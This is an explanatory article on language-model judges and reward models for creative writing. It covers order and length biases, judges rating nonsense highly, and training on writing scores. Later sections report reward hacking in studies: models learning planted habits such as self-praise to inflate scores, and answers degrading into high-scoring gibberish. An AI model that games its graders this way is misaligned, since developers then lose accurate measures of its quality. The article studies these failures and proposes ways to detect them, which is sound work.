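1. Each model responds to 32 prompts three times, which gives 96 texts. The prompts concentrate on things that models do badly, such as humour, romance and keeping track of where people are in a room.
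2. The judge scores each text separately against a rubric.
3. These scores give the model a provisional place in the ranking.
4. The judge compares the model's texts with those of models ranked near it. For each criterion, it names a winner and shows the size of the win with one to five plus signs.
5. A rating system called Glicko-2, which resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is, turns the results into ratings. Large wins count for more than narrow ones.
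6. If the model's place changes, it meets its new neighbours, until its place settles.

Codesota lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the benchmark's judge, while Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* lists the later Claude Sonnet 4. Ratings from different judges aren't comparable, so a leaderboard that changes its judge has to judge the old texts again. Wombatech also reports that, as precautions, the benchmark truncates long texts and shows the judge each pair in both orders.

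Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and runs a rival leaderboard, found that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. That is worse than a coin toss, but "as little as" suggests that 43% was the lowest of several figures. In one of Surge's examples, the prompt asked for a short story about leaving school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. EQ-Bench's second-ranked model used four metaphors in the first five sentences of its story, which an expert called "excessive to the point of parody". Surge's judges all preferred a story by Gemini 3 Flash.

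EQ-Bench's judge chose the story full of metaphors, even though it gave Gemini's story two plus signs for avoiding poetic overload and one for avoiding verbosity. The story it chose received 28 plus signs on the other seven criteria, including four for avoiding clichés. A single general impression, that the story was rich and literary, may have raised all seven scores. Asking the judge about each criterion separately, as Liu and colleagues did, might have reduced this effect.

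### An order-swap check on 100 pairs

A model judge's choice can depend on which text it reads first. Suppose a judge compares texts by models A and B on 100 prompts and sees each pair twice, once in each order:

| The judge's two choices | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A both times | 50 |
| B both times | 20 |
| Whichever text came first | 30 |

A wins 80% of comparisons when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Always putting A first would give it a lead of 241 Elo points, while always putting it second would give a tie. Averaging the two orders gives a win rate of 65% (95% interval: 57% to 73%), or a lead of 108 points.

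The evaluator could instead drop the 30 inconsistent pairs, which would leave A with 50 wins out of 70, or 71%. This probably overstates A's lead, because a judge is most likely to be inconsistent when two texts are close in quality. In all 30 of those pairs, the judge chose the first text both times. This suggests a bias towards the first position, since random mistakes would sometimes make it choose the second text both times.

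A likely cause is that the judge predicts its verdict the same way it predicts any other token. If "A" is slightly more probable than "B" regardless of the texts, that can decide the verdict when the texts are close in quality. Putting the texts in random order makes the average fair, but the evaluator still can't tell which verdicts depended on the order.

Swapping the order also can't reveal a bias unrelated to order, such as a preference for longer texts, because a judge that always picks the longer text gives the same verdict either way.

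### Length and compressed scores

Longer texts have an advantage when a judge gives credit for good features, because they contain more of them. Most criteria for creative writing reward something present, such as vivid detail, and few reward leaving things out. The judge in AlpacaEval preferred a model's wordier answers to its ordinary ones, as human voters also tend to. EQ-Bench limits the advantage by cutting texts short, but if this removes a story's last page, the judge can't assess the ending.

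Judges that give scores have another weakness, which is that they may give almost everything the same score. Liu and colleagues tried three judges with the same prompt. The last column here shows how often two ratings chosen at random would tie at the most common score:

| Judge | Most common score | Share of ratings | Ties at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 | 93% | 86% |
| Nemotron 49B | 8 | 47% | 22% |
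| gpt-oss-120b | 7 | 27% | 7% |

A judge that gives a 10 in 93% of its ratings is useless for ranking stories, however sensible its comments are. The instructions to score excellent work high and not to hedge towards the middle may have contributed to the high scores, but the other two judges had the same instructions and used more of the scale.

Liu and colleagues chose their judges by checking whether each one's scores clustered around one value, whether it separated the stories and ranked them as the other judges did, and whether its scores for different criteria rose and fell together. They dropped Qwen because its scores hardly varied. Its scores for different criteria were only weakly related, which would normally count in its favour, but this meant little because scores that hardly vary can't be strongly related to anything.

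The remaining two judges didn't agree much either. The reliability of their average was 0.206, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.47 for five ordinary readers of short passages in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's data. The figure is low partly because the measure also counts it as disagreement when one judge generally gives lower scores than the other. Even so, anyone using these scores to choose the better of two stories would be relying mostly on one judge's quirks.

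In 2024, EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* ran a similar test of possible judges. For each judge, it reported the spread of scores across models and the self-bias, which is the difference between the judge's score for its own writing and the predicted score. A wide spread is only a rough sign of a good judge, since the scores could still rank the models in the wrong order.

### Heilig's literary nonsense

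Surge's example suggests that a judge can mistake the features of literary writing for good writing. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested this using text that had those features but no meaning. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report published by The Star, describes his tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words for parts of the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models many times to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." The models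 rated it highly, and they consistently preferred nonsense even with reasoning switched on.

The report gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. A judge could also reasonably find atmospheric prose more literary than three flat statements. More importantly, the ratings stayed high after the sentences had stopped meaning anything. Nonsense also affected how the models judged content. When Heilig added it to an argument, their rating of the argument could go up or down.

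After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT started calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had noticed the phrases and changed the model to recognise them. The model may instead have learned them from web pages about his work. In either case, a later model could pass the old test without being a better judge.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, agreed that this was a way to short-circuit a model's judgement, but said "it's just not clear to me that it's so very different for human beings". He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. People do sometimes admire prose they don't understand, so Heilig's comparison would be stronger if human readers had rated the same sentences.

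A model's blind spot can distort an evaluation more than a human reader's. Ten readers may be impressed by different kinds of nonsense, so their errors partly cancel out, whereas one model repeats the same error across a million ratings. A writer who discovers the error can also exploit it repeatedly. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of journals that use models to review submissions.

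### When a judge's reasons don't match its scores

Reading a judge's explanations might help catch such errors. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) tested whether the explanations describe what affects the score. He had DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, rate passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. He then damaged each passage in several ways and had the model rate the damaged versions.

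In the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, for example, the version with simpler vocabulary changes "spiteful" to "mean" and "venom" to "anger". The version without Morrison's voice says that the house at 124 was haunted and had a malevolent presence. These are the average losses on a 10-point scale over five runs:

| What Moëll damaged | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery | 0.56 |
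| Rhythm | 1.99 |
| Voice | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

When explaining its ratings of good writing, the model often praised precise word choice. Yet making the vocabulary plainer lowered its ratings less than any other change did. The drop was almost the same for a second model, Qwen QwQ, at 0.40 points. One explanation is that the model writes the kind of praise that reviewers usually give, while other features determine the score. A developer who relied on the praise and worked on word choice could therefore gain very little.

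But the losses depend on how heavily Moëll edited. Replacing a few words is a smaller change than rewriting a passage in a neutral voice, so the table can't show that vocabulary matters less to the model in general. He also had no human ratings. Readers might agree that a few plainer adjectives do little harm to *Beloved*, in which case the scores would be right and only the explanations misleading.

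The model may also have scored some passages higher because they were famous. The Morrison, García Márquez and Woolf passages came from a set of 30 texts that the model also rated. It named the author or work for 6 of the 30, including these three, and all 6 were literature or prestigious journalism. Moëll tried to test the effect of fame by writing imitations of five famous authors on new subjects. The imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3, but this gap may reflect quality rather than fame, since one would expect a researcher's imitations to be worse than the originals.

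Heilig found that fancy words raised GPT's ratings, while Moëll found that plain ones barely lowered DeepSeek's. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and the texts were both different. Heilig started with sentences that had almost no style, so ornate words changed their style completely, whereas Moëll's passages kept their rhythm and structure when the vocabulary changed. An evaluator would need to run both kinds of test on the judge they plan to use.

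### LitReview Arena and the human drafts

Many comparisons of AI writing include human texts, so the judge must treat both fairly. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so, using literature reviews. They matched 105 people with experience writing AI papers to topics they knew. These experts compared anonymous drafts in random order and said which they would rather use as a starting point. They also judged the drafts' coverage, support for claims, structure and suggestions for research.

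The experts clearly preferred the human drafts. AI systems won only 208 of the 904 matches against them that had a winner, or 23%. Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to a model judge, Qwen3-235B, with a minimal prompt, and calculated ratings from its choices in the same way:

| Author of the draft | Experts' rating | Model judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
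| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 | 1,370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

A human draft should beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time according to the experts' ratings, but only about once in 280,000 comparisons according to the judge's. The second figure isn't a realistic forecast, because the gap between Bradley–Terry ratings can grow almost without limit when a judge nearly always chooses the same side. But a developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that GPT-5.2 wrote far better than human authors.

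The judge's main fault is specific to human writing. Without the human drafts, the judge and the experts rank the nine AI systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Including the human drafts lowers the correlation between the two columns to 0.64. (Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, perhaps because they compared the judge with the experts' votes on the 500 sampled pairs.)

Compared with the experts' ranking of the nine AI systems, the judge's ranking swapped two pairs of neighbours, and a Qwen system moved up both times. This could mean that the judge favours its own model family, but the experts had rated the systems in each pair within 40 points of each other, so the swaps could also be due to chance. The judge's preference for AI text in general is much larger. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge treats the fluency typical of models as a sign of quality. Text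 that resembles a model's own output is also more predictable to it, and the model may prefer such text for that reason, much as people prefer familiar wording.

Adding a second judge would probably not have helped. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen made the same choice on overall usefulness 74.7% of the time, but Qwen matched the experts only 60.6% of the time, counting a comparison as half a match when the experts had no preference. If two judges were each right about 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree only 52% of the time. The two models therefore seem to share many of their mistakes, which a majority vote would not correct.

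Differences in taste can't explain the result for overall usefulness, because pairs of experts agreed 86.1% of the time. They agreed only 55.6% of the time about support for claims and about suggestions for research. On those two questions, a judge's disagreement with one expert is poor evidence that the judge is wrong.

### Where model judges agree with people

Model judges do best at ranking AI systems that differ clearly, using many texts from each. LMSYS found a rank correlation of 0.94 between its model-judged test and Chatbot Arena for 20 leading models, and 89.1% agreement on a stricter measure that accounts for uncertainty in the scores. MT-bench, an older test, had a correlation of 0.91 but only about 25% agreement on that measure. It used just 160 prompts per model, too few to separate most of the models reliably.

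The requests were mostly general, so the figures are weak evidence about prose. Some of the agreement may also have come from a shared preference for long answers.

A judge can rank models correctly even if it is often wrong about individual texts. Suppose experts prefer model A's text in 70% of pairs, and a judge picks the experts' choice only 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge will choose A in

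$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$$

of pairs. Over 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points, so A comes out ahead. The judge has greatly understated A's lead but got the order right. This works only if its mistakes don't favour one side, which was the problem with the human drafts. It also doesn't help a writer who wants to know which of two particular drafts to send.

Large differences between texts are also easier for a judge to detect. Telling *Mrs Dalloway* from a forum post is much easier than telling a good short story from a slightly better one. DeepSeek R1 sorted Moëll's 30 texts into six classes, from Nobel Prize winners' novels to anonymous forum posts, and got 24 right. Recognising famous authors doesn't explain this result, because the model correctly classified 20 of the 24 texts it didn't identify.

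Examples of expert choices can improve a judge. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen up to three earlier comparisons with a similar structure and up to three on a similar topic, along with research suggestions from human drafts. This version, called LitJudge, had a rank correlation of 0.792 with the experts for overall usefulness. Randomly chosen examples helped less. The method also worked with GPT, Claude and Llama models as judges. However, the research suggestions came only from human drafts, so the judge may have partly learned to recognise human drafts. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a judge tuned to current experts could penalise good but unconventional work.

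### Validating a judge

An evaluator can check a judge before relying on it and repeat the checks later:

1. **Swap the order.** Show the judge every pair both ways and report the two win rates as well as their average. If the verdict often changes with the order, the judge can't support conclusions about individual texts.
2. **Plant bad texts.** Take 40 good texts and damage a copy of each. Some copies can have their paragraphs shuffled or their voice flattened, and others can contain impressive nonsense like Heilig's. Keep the lengths similar, and make a few bad copies longer than the originals. If the judge prefers the damaged copy in 6 of the 40 pairs, reading those six should show what fools it.
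3. **Compare with experts.** Collect expert choices on at least 200 pairs that nobody used to write or adjust the judge's prompt, and have two experts judge each pair separately. If the judge matches an expert 70% of the time, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The experts' agreement with each other shows whether that is good.
4. **Break the result down.** Look separately at emails and stories, at texts by the judge's own family of models, and at human texts. A group of 50 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 points, so any group that matters needs more.
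5. **Recheck when the models change.** A judge that ranked last year's models well may fail on new ones with different habits. Qwen would have looked excellent in a test on the nine AI systems and gone badly wrong once the human drafts arrived. The planted texts need replacing too, since a newer judge may have seen the old ones during training.

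## Training a model on a writing score

An evaluator gives a judge texts that already exist. In training, the language model writes new texts, and each update makes the high-scoring kind more common. A mistake that the judge makes once in a hundred texts can therefore become the model's usual way of writing. Training on judges that admire nonsense, like those in Heilig's tests, would produce more nonsense. (Fine-tuning on an author's books avoids this risk, because it needs no score.)

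### Learning a score from pairs

The usual reward model is scalar, meaning that it reads one text and returns one number. To build it, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a number, and train it on pairs. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, use the standard loss, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two scores:

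$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The imaginary reward model gave the chatty bread answer 2.1 and the plain one 1.4. If an editor prefers the plain answer, the loss is 1.10, and training raises that answer's score and lowers the other's. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 0.40 if they were swapped. It depends on which answer the editor chose but not on why, so the reward model might learn that good answers reach the cause quickly, or just that they are short.

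A generative reward model outputs its verdict as text. In the simplest version, it is given two texts and predicts "A" or "B" as the next token. Other versions first generate criteria or an assessment, which developers can read. Developers can also sample several verdicts and take the majority. Written assessments are slow, however, because each may take hundreds of tokens and a training run can need millions of verdicts.

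### Two tests of whether reasoning helps

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of reward model on pairs of responses meant to differ only in taste. Twenty language models responded to creative requests in English and Chinese, from eulogies to science fiction. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Eleven trained annotators then rated responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to publish.

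A pair entered the benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. This produced 1,800 pairs. The table gives the share in which each reward model scored the preferred text higher:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
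| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7%, little better than guessing, whereas reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a general test in which the worse answer often contains a factual error or unsafe content. The three generative models averaged 64.6% across both languages. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste probably requires reasoning, but they compare the scalar models' average with 81.8%, which one generative model scored in one language.

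The table gives other reasons for doubt. AceMath's developers built it to grade maths, but its English results are the same as those of the much larger Skywork Gemma in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Two of the generative models each have 7 billion parameters and reason before giving a verdict, yet their English scores differ by 25 points, so reasoning can't explain the gap. The researchers also tried 14 general-purpose models as judges, and those designed to reason did no better than the others.

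They also report large swings between genres, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. The percentages in that column suggest that there were only 11 poetry pairs and that AceMath got 2 right. A model guessing at random would do that badly about one time in thirty, and the full results contain 112 such figures.

Fein and colleagues paired stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum in reply to the same request, and treated the one with more upvotes as better. One request was for a story with a twist in 50 words or fewer, and in the more popular of two replies, a singer bows to applause and then reaches for the shampoo. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner of each pair had to have clearly more than the loser despite being posted later. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827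 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

This filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction levelled off at 70% accuracy and usually picked the longer story. Trained on the filtered pairs, the best scalar model and the best generative model both reached about 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate judge without special training, reached 73%. When the generative model had to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 72%.

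The two studies disagree about reasoning partly because they tested different things. *LitBench* trained its reasoning and non-reasoning versions on the same pairs, which makes its comparison fairer than the one in *Beyond Correctness*. But its reasoning model learned to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1, which judged only 70.2% of the test pairs correctly. Copying a weaker judge's reasons may well have passed on its mistakes. The RM-R1 models in *Beyond Correctness* had also learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards reasons that lead to the right verdict. Their advantage might come from that, or from other differences in training data that the study did not control for.

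The labels also differ in how easily a model can reconstruct them by reasoning. A model can partly reconstruct the choices of annotators who follow written guidelines about originality and style, but working out why a joke did well on Reddit is harder.

Wei and colleagues provide some evidence in *UniCreative* that a reward model can write before it judges without losing accuracy. Their model first lists criteria for the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card. After training on *LitBench*'s pairs, it reached 80.7% accuracy. However, it started from a newer model, and they did not train a version that skipped the criteria.

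A reward model used in training has to score text written by language models, but *LitBench*'s stories were written by people. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred the top pick to the bottom one 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin for the best and worst of 64 stories, although the 2025 version of *LitBench* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

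### A reward model built from editors' changes

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers edit paragraphs written by language models and score each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after. The original and edited versions form a pair with much the same content, so they differ mostly in what the editor thought needed fixing. A thousand edited paragraphs were enough to train a small reward model on both the pairs and the scores.

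They tested it on five sets of judgements, alongside other models and Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text:

| Test set | Edit-based reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI text against human text | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Long stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Famous authors against trained imitators | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers judged by crowd votes | 51.0% | 48.4% |
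| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The average counts each set equally. Weighted by the number of pairs, the reward model's accuracy is about 70%. An AI detector doesn't measure prose quality but still averages 65%, because people usually preferred human text to AI text. The comparisons of edited drafts and of human writers are better evidence that the reward model measures writing quality.

On the crowd votes it did no better than chance. *LitBench*'s reward model, trained on Reddit users' preferences, was close to chance on four of these five sets and got 47.8% of the edited drafts right. Each reward model seems to have learned the preferences of the readers it was trained on more than a general sense of good writing, so a developer who trains on either is also choosing which readers' preferences to optimise for.

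Chakrabarty and colleagues then used their reward model to improve 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They fine-tuned both models on the editors' changes to find weak phrases, rewrite them and put the new wording into the draft. Each model produced 20 edited versions of a draft, and they used the reward model to choose one. Nine professional writers ranked the original, a random edited version and the chosen one, with three writers judging each set.

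The average ranks were 2.26 for the original, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the chosen version, so most of the improvement came from the selection. The writers agreed with the reward model's order 66% of the time overall. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The reward model can therefore find a clearly better draft among 20 but can't reliably choose between the best two.

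This method makes the model write 20 versions for every answer it delivers. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer who finds a fault in the reward model can replace the reward model without retraining the model that writes the answers.

### Rewarding wins over the model's own drafts

Reinforcement learning instead trains the model that writes. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba project, started from the base version of Qwen3-32B and used no example replies. The team first trained a generative reward model that reads two texts, writes principles and an assessment, and scores both texts out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the first sample assessments. Of 1,000 pairs, the team kept the assessments for the 500 on which Claude agreed with the human choice whichever text came first.

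They then trained the writer as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one request, for example 16.
2. The training program picks one of them at random as a reference.
3. The reward model compares the answers with the reference.
4. An answer that wins gets a reward of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1. Training makes the winners more likely.
5. If the results are too one-sided, the program discards the request. With 14 wins and 2 losses, the rewards add up to 12. Divided by 16, that is 0.75, which is above the limit of 0.6.

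A fixed reference would soon become too easy to beat, but a reference chosen from the model's own answers improves with the model. However, the reward is then purely relative, so half the answers could keep winning even if all of them were getting worse.

For comparison, the team also trained with a scalar reward model, and repeated both methods on a version of Qwen that had already learned from example replies:

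| Starting model | Reward | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base | Scalar | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base | Pairwise (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| With example replies | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| With example replies | Scalar | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| With example replies | Pairwise (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Models produced all these scores. A model judge marks WritingBench, and the team scored its in-house test with a separate reward model trained on preferences about the same test requests. The highest WritingBench score, 8.87, went to a model whose answers had become mostly gibberish.

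Human evaluators compared Writing-R1 with other versions of the model on 166 requests. They judged it better than the version without a reward 47 times, worse 13 times and equal 106 times, which is a clear gain. They judged it better than the version trained with the scalar reward 28 times, worse 18 times and equal 120 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody reports human judgements of Writing-Zero.

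The pairwise reward model matched people's preferences less often than the scalar model on the team's creative writing test (57.5% against 64.7%), yet training the base model with the pairwise model produced a better writer. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs evidently doesn't show how well a reward model will handle the strange texts that training can produce. But Jia and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, so the comparison can't show which change prevented the gibberish.

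### Combining a writing score with rules

A writing score alone may reward a beautiful slogan that is twice the permitted length. In *RLMR*, a Tencent project, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a second model that lists the requirements in a request and passes an answer only if it meets all of them. They did not give this check a fixed weight, because an answer that broke the rules might still have come out ahead if its writing score was very high.

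Their method instead subtracts a penalty just large enough to put every rule-breaking answer below the group's average. For $n$ answers, of which $k$ break a rule, it is

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\,\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_i$ is the writing score of answer $i$, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the rule-breakers and $\gamma$ is how far below the average that answer must end up.

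Suppose four slogans score 9, 8, 6 and 5, and only the first is too long. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is $(36 + 4 - 28)/3 = 4$, which lowers the first slogan's score to 5 and the group's average to 6. Training now discourages the first slogan, which it would otherwise have reinforced most, and reinforces the second.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reward | WritingBench | Wins against references | Complex instructions followed |
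|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% |
| Adjustable penalty | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% |

Rewarding only the rules made the writing worse, which supports the worry about training on whatever a developer can check. Rewarding only the writing score made the model worse at following instructions and lengthened its answers to an average of more than 1,400 tokens. The penalty produced better results than either reward alone, but Claude models judged the first two columns. Even the best version lost almost nine times in ten to the reference answers, which experts had chosen from strong models' answers.

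Human evaluators compared the methods on 200 requests, with ties allowed. They preferred the adjustable penalty to the writing score alone in 45.5% of cases and to the fixed average in 33.5%. Liao and colleagues give a win rate of 72.75% in their abstract. That is 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which would be correct only if the rest were all ties.

In *UniCreative* (April 2026), Wei and colleagues, several of whom work at Baidu, combined a pairwise reward with rules about planning and length. The model writes six answers to a request. An answer gains 2 points if the reward model prefers it to another of the six, and loses 2 if not. It loses 5 points if it includes a plan for a short text such as a greeting, or lacks one for a long text. An answer of the wrong length can lose up to 5 more.

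Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and the share of its greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. Critic models did the scoring, and the paper reports no comparison of the trained models by human judges.

Accuracy in choosing whether to plan also rose, from 74.5% to 91.4%. Wei and colleagues call this an emergent ability, but the reward trained it directly. For short texts, the reward gives more weight to following the planning rule than to writing well. A greeting written with a plan gets −3 even if it wins its comparison, which is lower than the −2 for a greeting that loses without a plan.

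In the Huawei-led project *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model during training for resembling a reference answer in content and style, without using a reward model. To score content, a program looks for the reference's keywords and checks their order. If the plain bread answer is the reference, the keywords might be "starch", "cools", "firm" and "room temperature". The chatty answer contains all four but mentions cooling before starch, so the longest sequence in the right order has three keywords, and the score is 3/4.

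For style, another model writes short programs that check features such as length and formatting. Both bread answers would pass a check for fewer than 60 words and no headings, even though they differ in style. GPT-4o mini wrote the references, so this method also trains a model to copy that chatbot's length and layout. The method raised the largest Qwen version's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 35.6% to 41.4%, while an ordinary reward model raised it to 37.6%. A model was again the judge, and the test covers general requests.

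### When the score rises and the writing gets worse

The gibberish in Alibaba's experiment is an extreme case of over-optimisation. Early in training, a higher reward usually means better answers. Later, when the easy improvements run out, the model starts producing texts that the reward model scores too highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's score as true quality. They used the large model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised answers against the small models, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing.

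For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The constant $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the errors in the reward model take over. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

Here is an example with invented constants, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. The measured reward follows the same formula with $b = 0.1$:

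| Drift $d$ | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 9.0 | 0.1 |

True quality peaks at a drift of about 4.5. A developer who sees only the measured reward has no reason to stop there, and by a drift of 12 almost all of the improvement is gone. If a better reward model lowered $b$ for true quality from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak would move to a drift of 10.3 and rise from 1.8 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training pairs delayed the decline in true quality.

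Choosing the best of several drafts follows a slightly different curve, $d(a - b\,d)$, and usually involves much less drift. For the best of 20 drafts, the KL divergence is at most $\ln 20 - 19/20$, or about 2.05, so $d$ is at most about 1.4. This may be why selection worked well for Chakrabarty and colleagues even though their reward model was far from perfect.

These curves describe older models, and another model stood in for human readers. None of the studies here measured the same curve for prose with human judges, so a developer can't look up how much training is safe.

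Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking by giving a judge a known weakness. They trained Qwen3-4B on a model judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen habit, such as praising its own answer. They recorded the score with and without the bonus so they could see when the two diverged. In six of eight runs, the model learned the habit, and the total score then kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

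In an instruction-following task, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words at around step 116, a bonus for a particular format at step 301 and a bonus for self-praise at step 478. Habits that already tended to accompany good answers spread soonest because the ordinary score reinforced them too. This suggests that a writing judge's most dangerous weakness may be overrating features that are common in good writing. For example, a judge that slightly overrates metaphor would be easy to exploit because good stories often contain metaphors.

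The damage extended to writing, although neither training task was creative. Qwen3-4B scored 4.5 on WritingBench before training. After training on instructions, it scored 4.4 without a bonus and between 3.9 and 4.0 with one. After training on health questions, it scored 4.1 without a bonus and 3.3 with the bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, another test with a model judge, the scores of some affected models hardly fell, perhaps because its judge gives high scores to the same habits.

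A fixed bonus is cruder than a real judge's biases, which come mixed together. But self-praise also appeared in Alibaba's experiment without anyone planting it. The model trained from the base version on the scalar reward wrote answers averaging 1,872 in length, of which 417 explained how well the answer met the request. Writing-Zero's answers averaged 1,292, with 58 spent on such explanation.

### Remedies and their costs

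As the writing model changes, its texts become less like those the reward model was trained on. The most direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of its current output and retrain the reward model. At the rate Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid, three expert judgements on each of 1,000 short pairs would cost $22,500, and collecting them would interrupt training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes a cheaper approach called Cooper, which updates the reward model alongside the writing model. For prose, however, these updates still need reliable judgements, and a model's judgements aren't reliable just because they agree with each other.

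Using several graders makes it harder for a model to exploit one grader's quirks. The developer can average their scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest. This multiplies the computation required and works only when the graders make different mistakes. Qwen and DeepSeek often made the same ones when judging literature reviews. Asking the same grader twice adds even less. When Jia and colleagues did this, Writing-Zero's in-house score rose from 3.84 to 3.86.

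Rules against known tricks, such as a penalty for length or self-praise, are easy to add, but each addition to the reward gives the model something else to exploit. A length penalty that stops padding may encourage the compressed phrasing that Clark and colleagues produced in their small model.

Developers can also use a KL penalty to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, but the penalty limits real improvements as well as changes that only raise the score. Gao and colleagues found that it gave no better quality for the same amount of drift, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

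Stopping early takes no extra computing, but the developer has to know when quality has peaked. One way to find out is to save a copy of the model every few hundred steps and have three editors judge each of 100 pairs of texts, one from the saved copy and one from the starting model. Each check would cost about $2,250, and the win rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in quality but not to find the exact peak.

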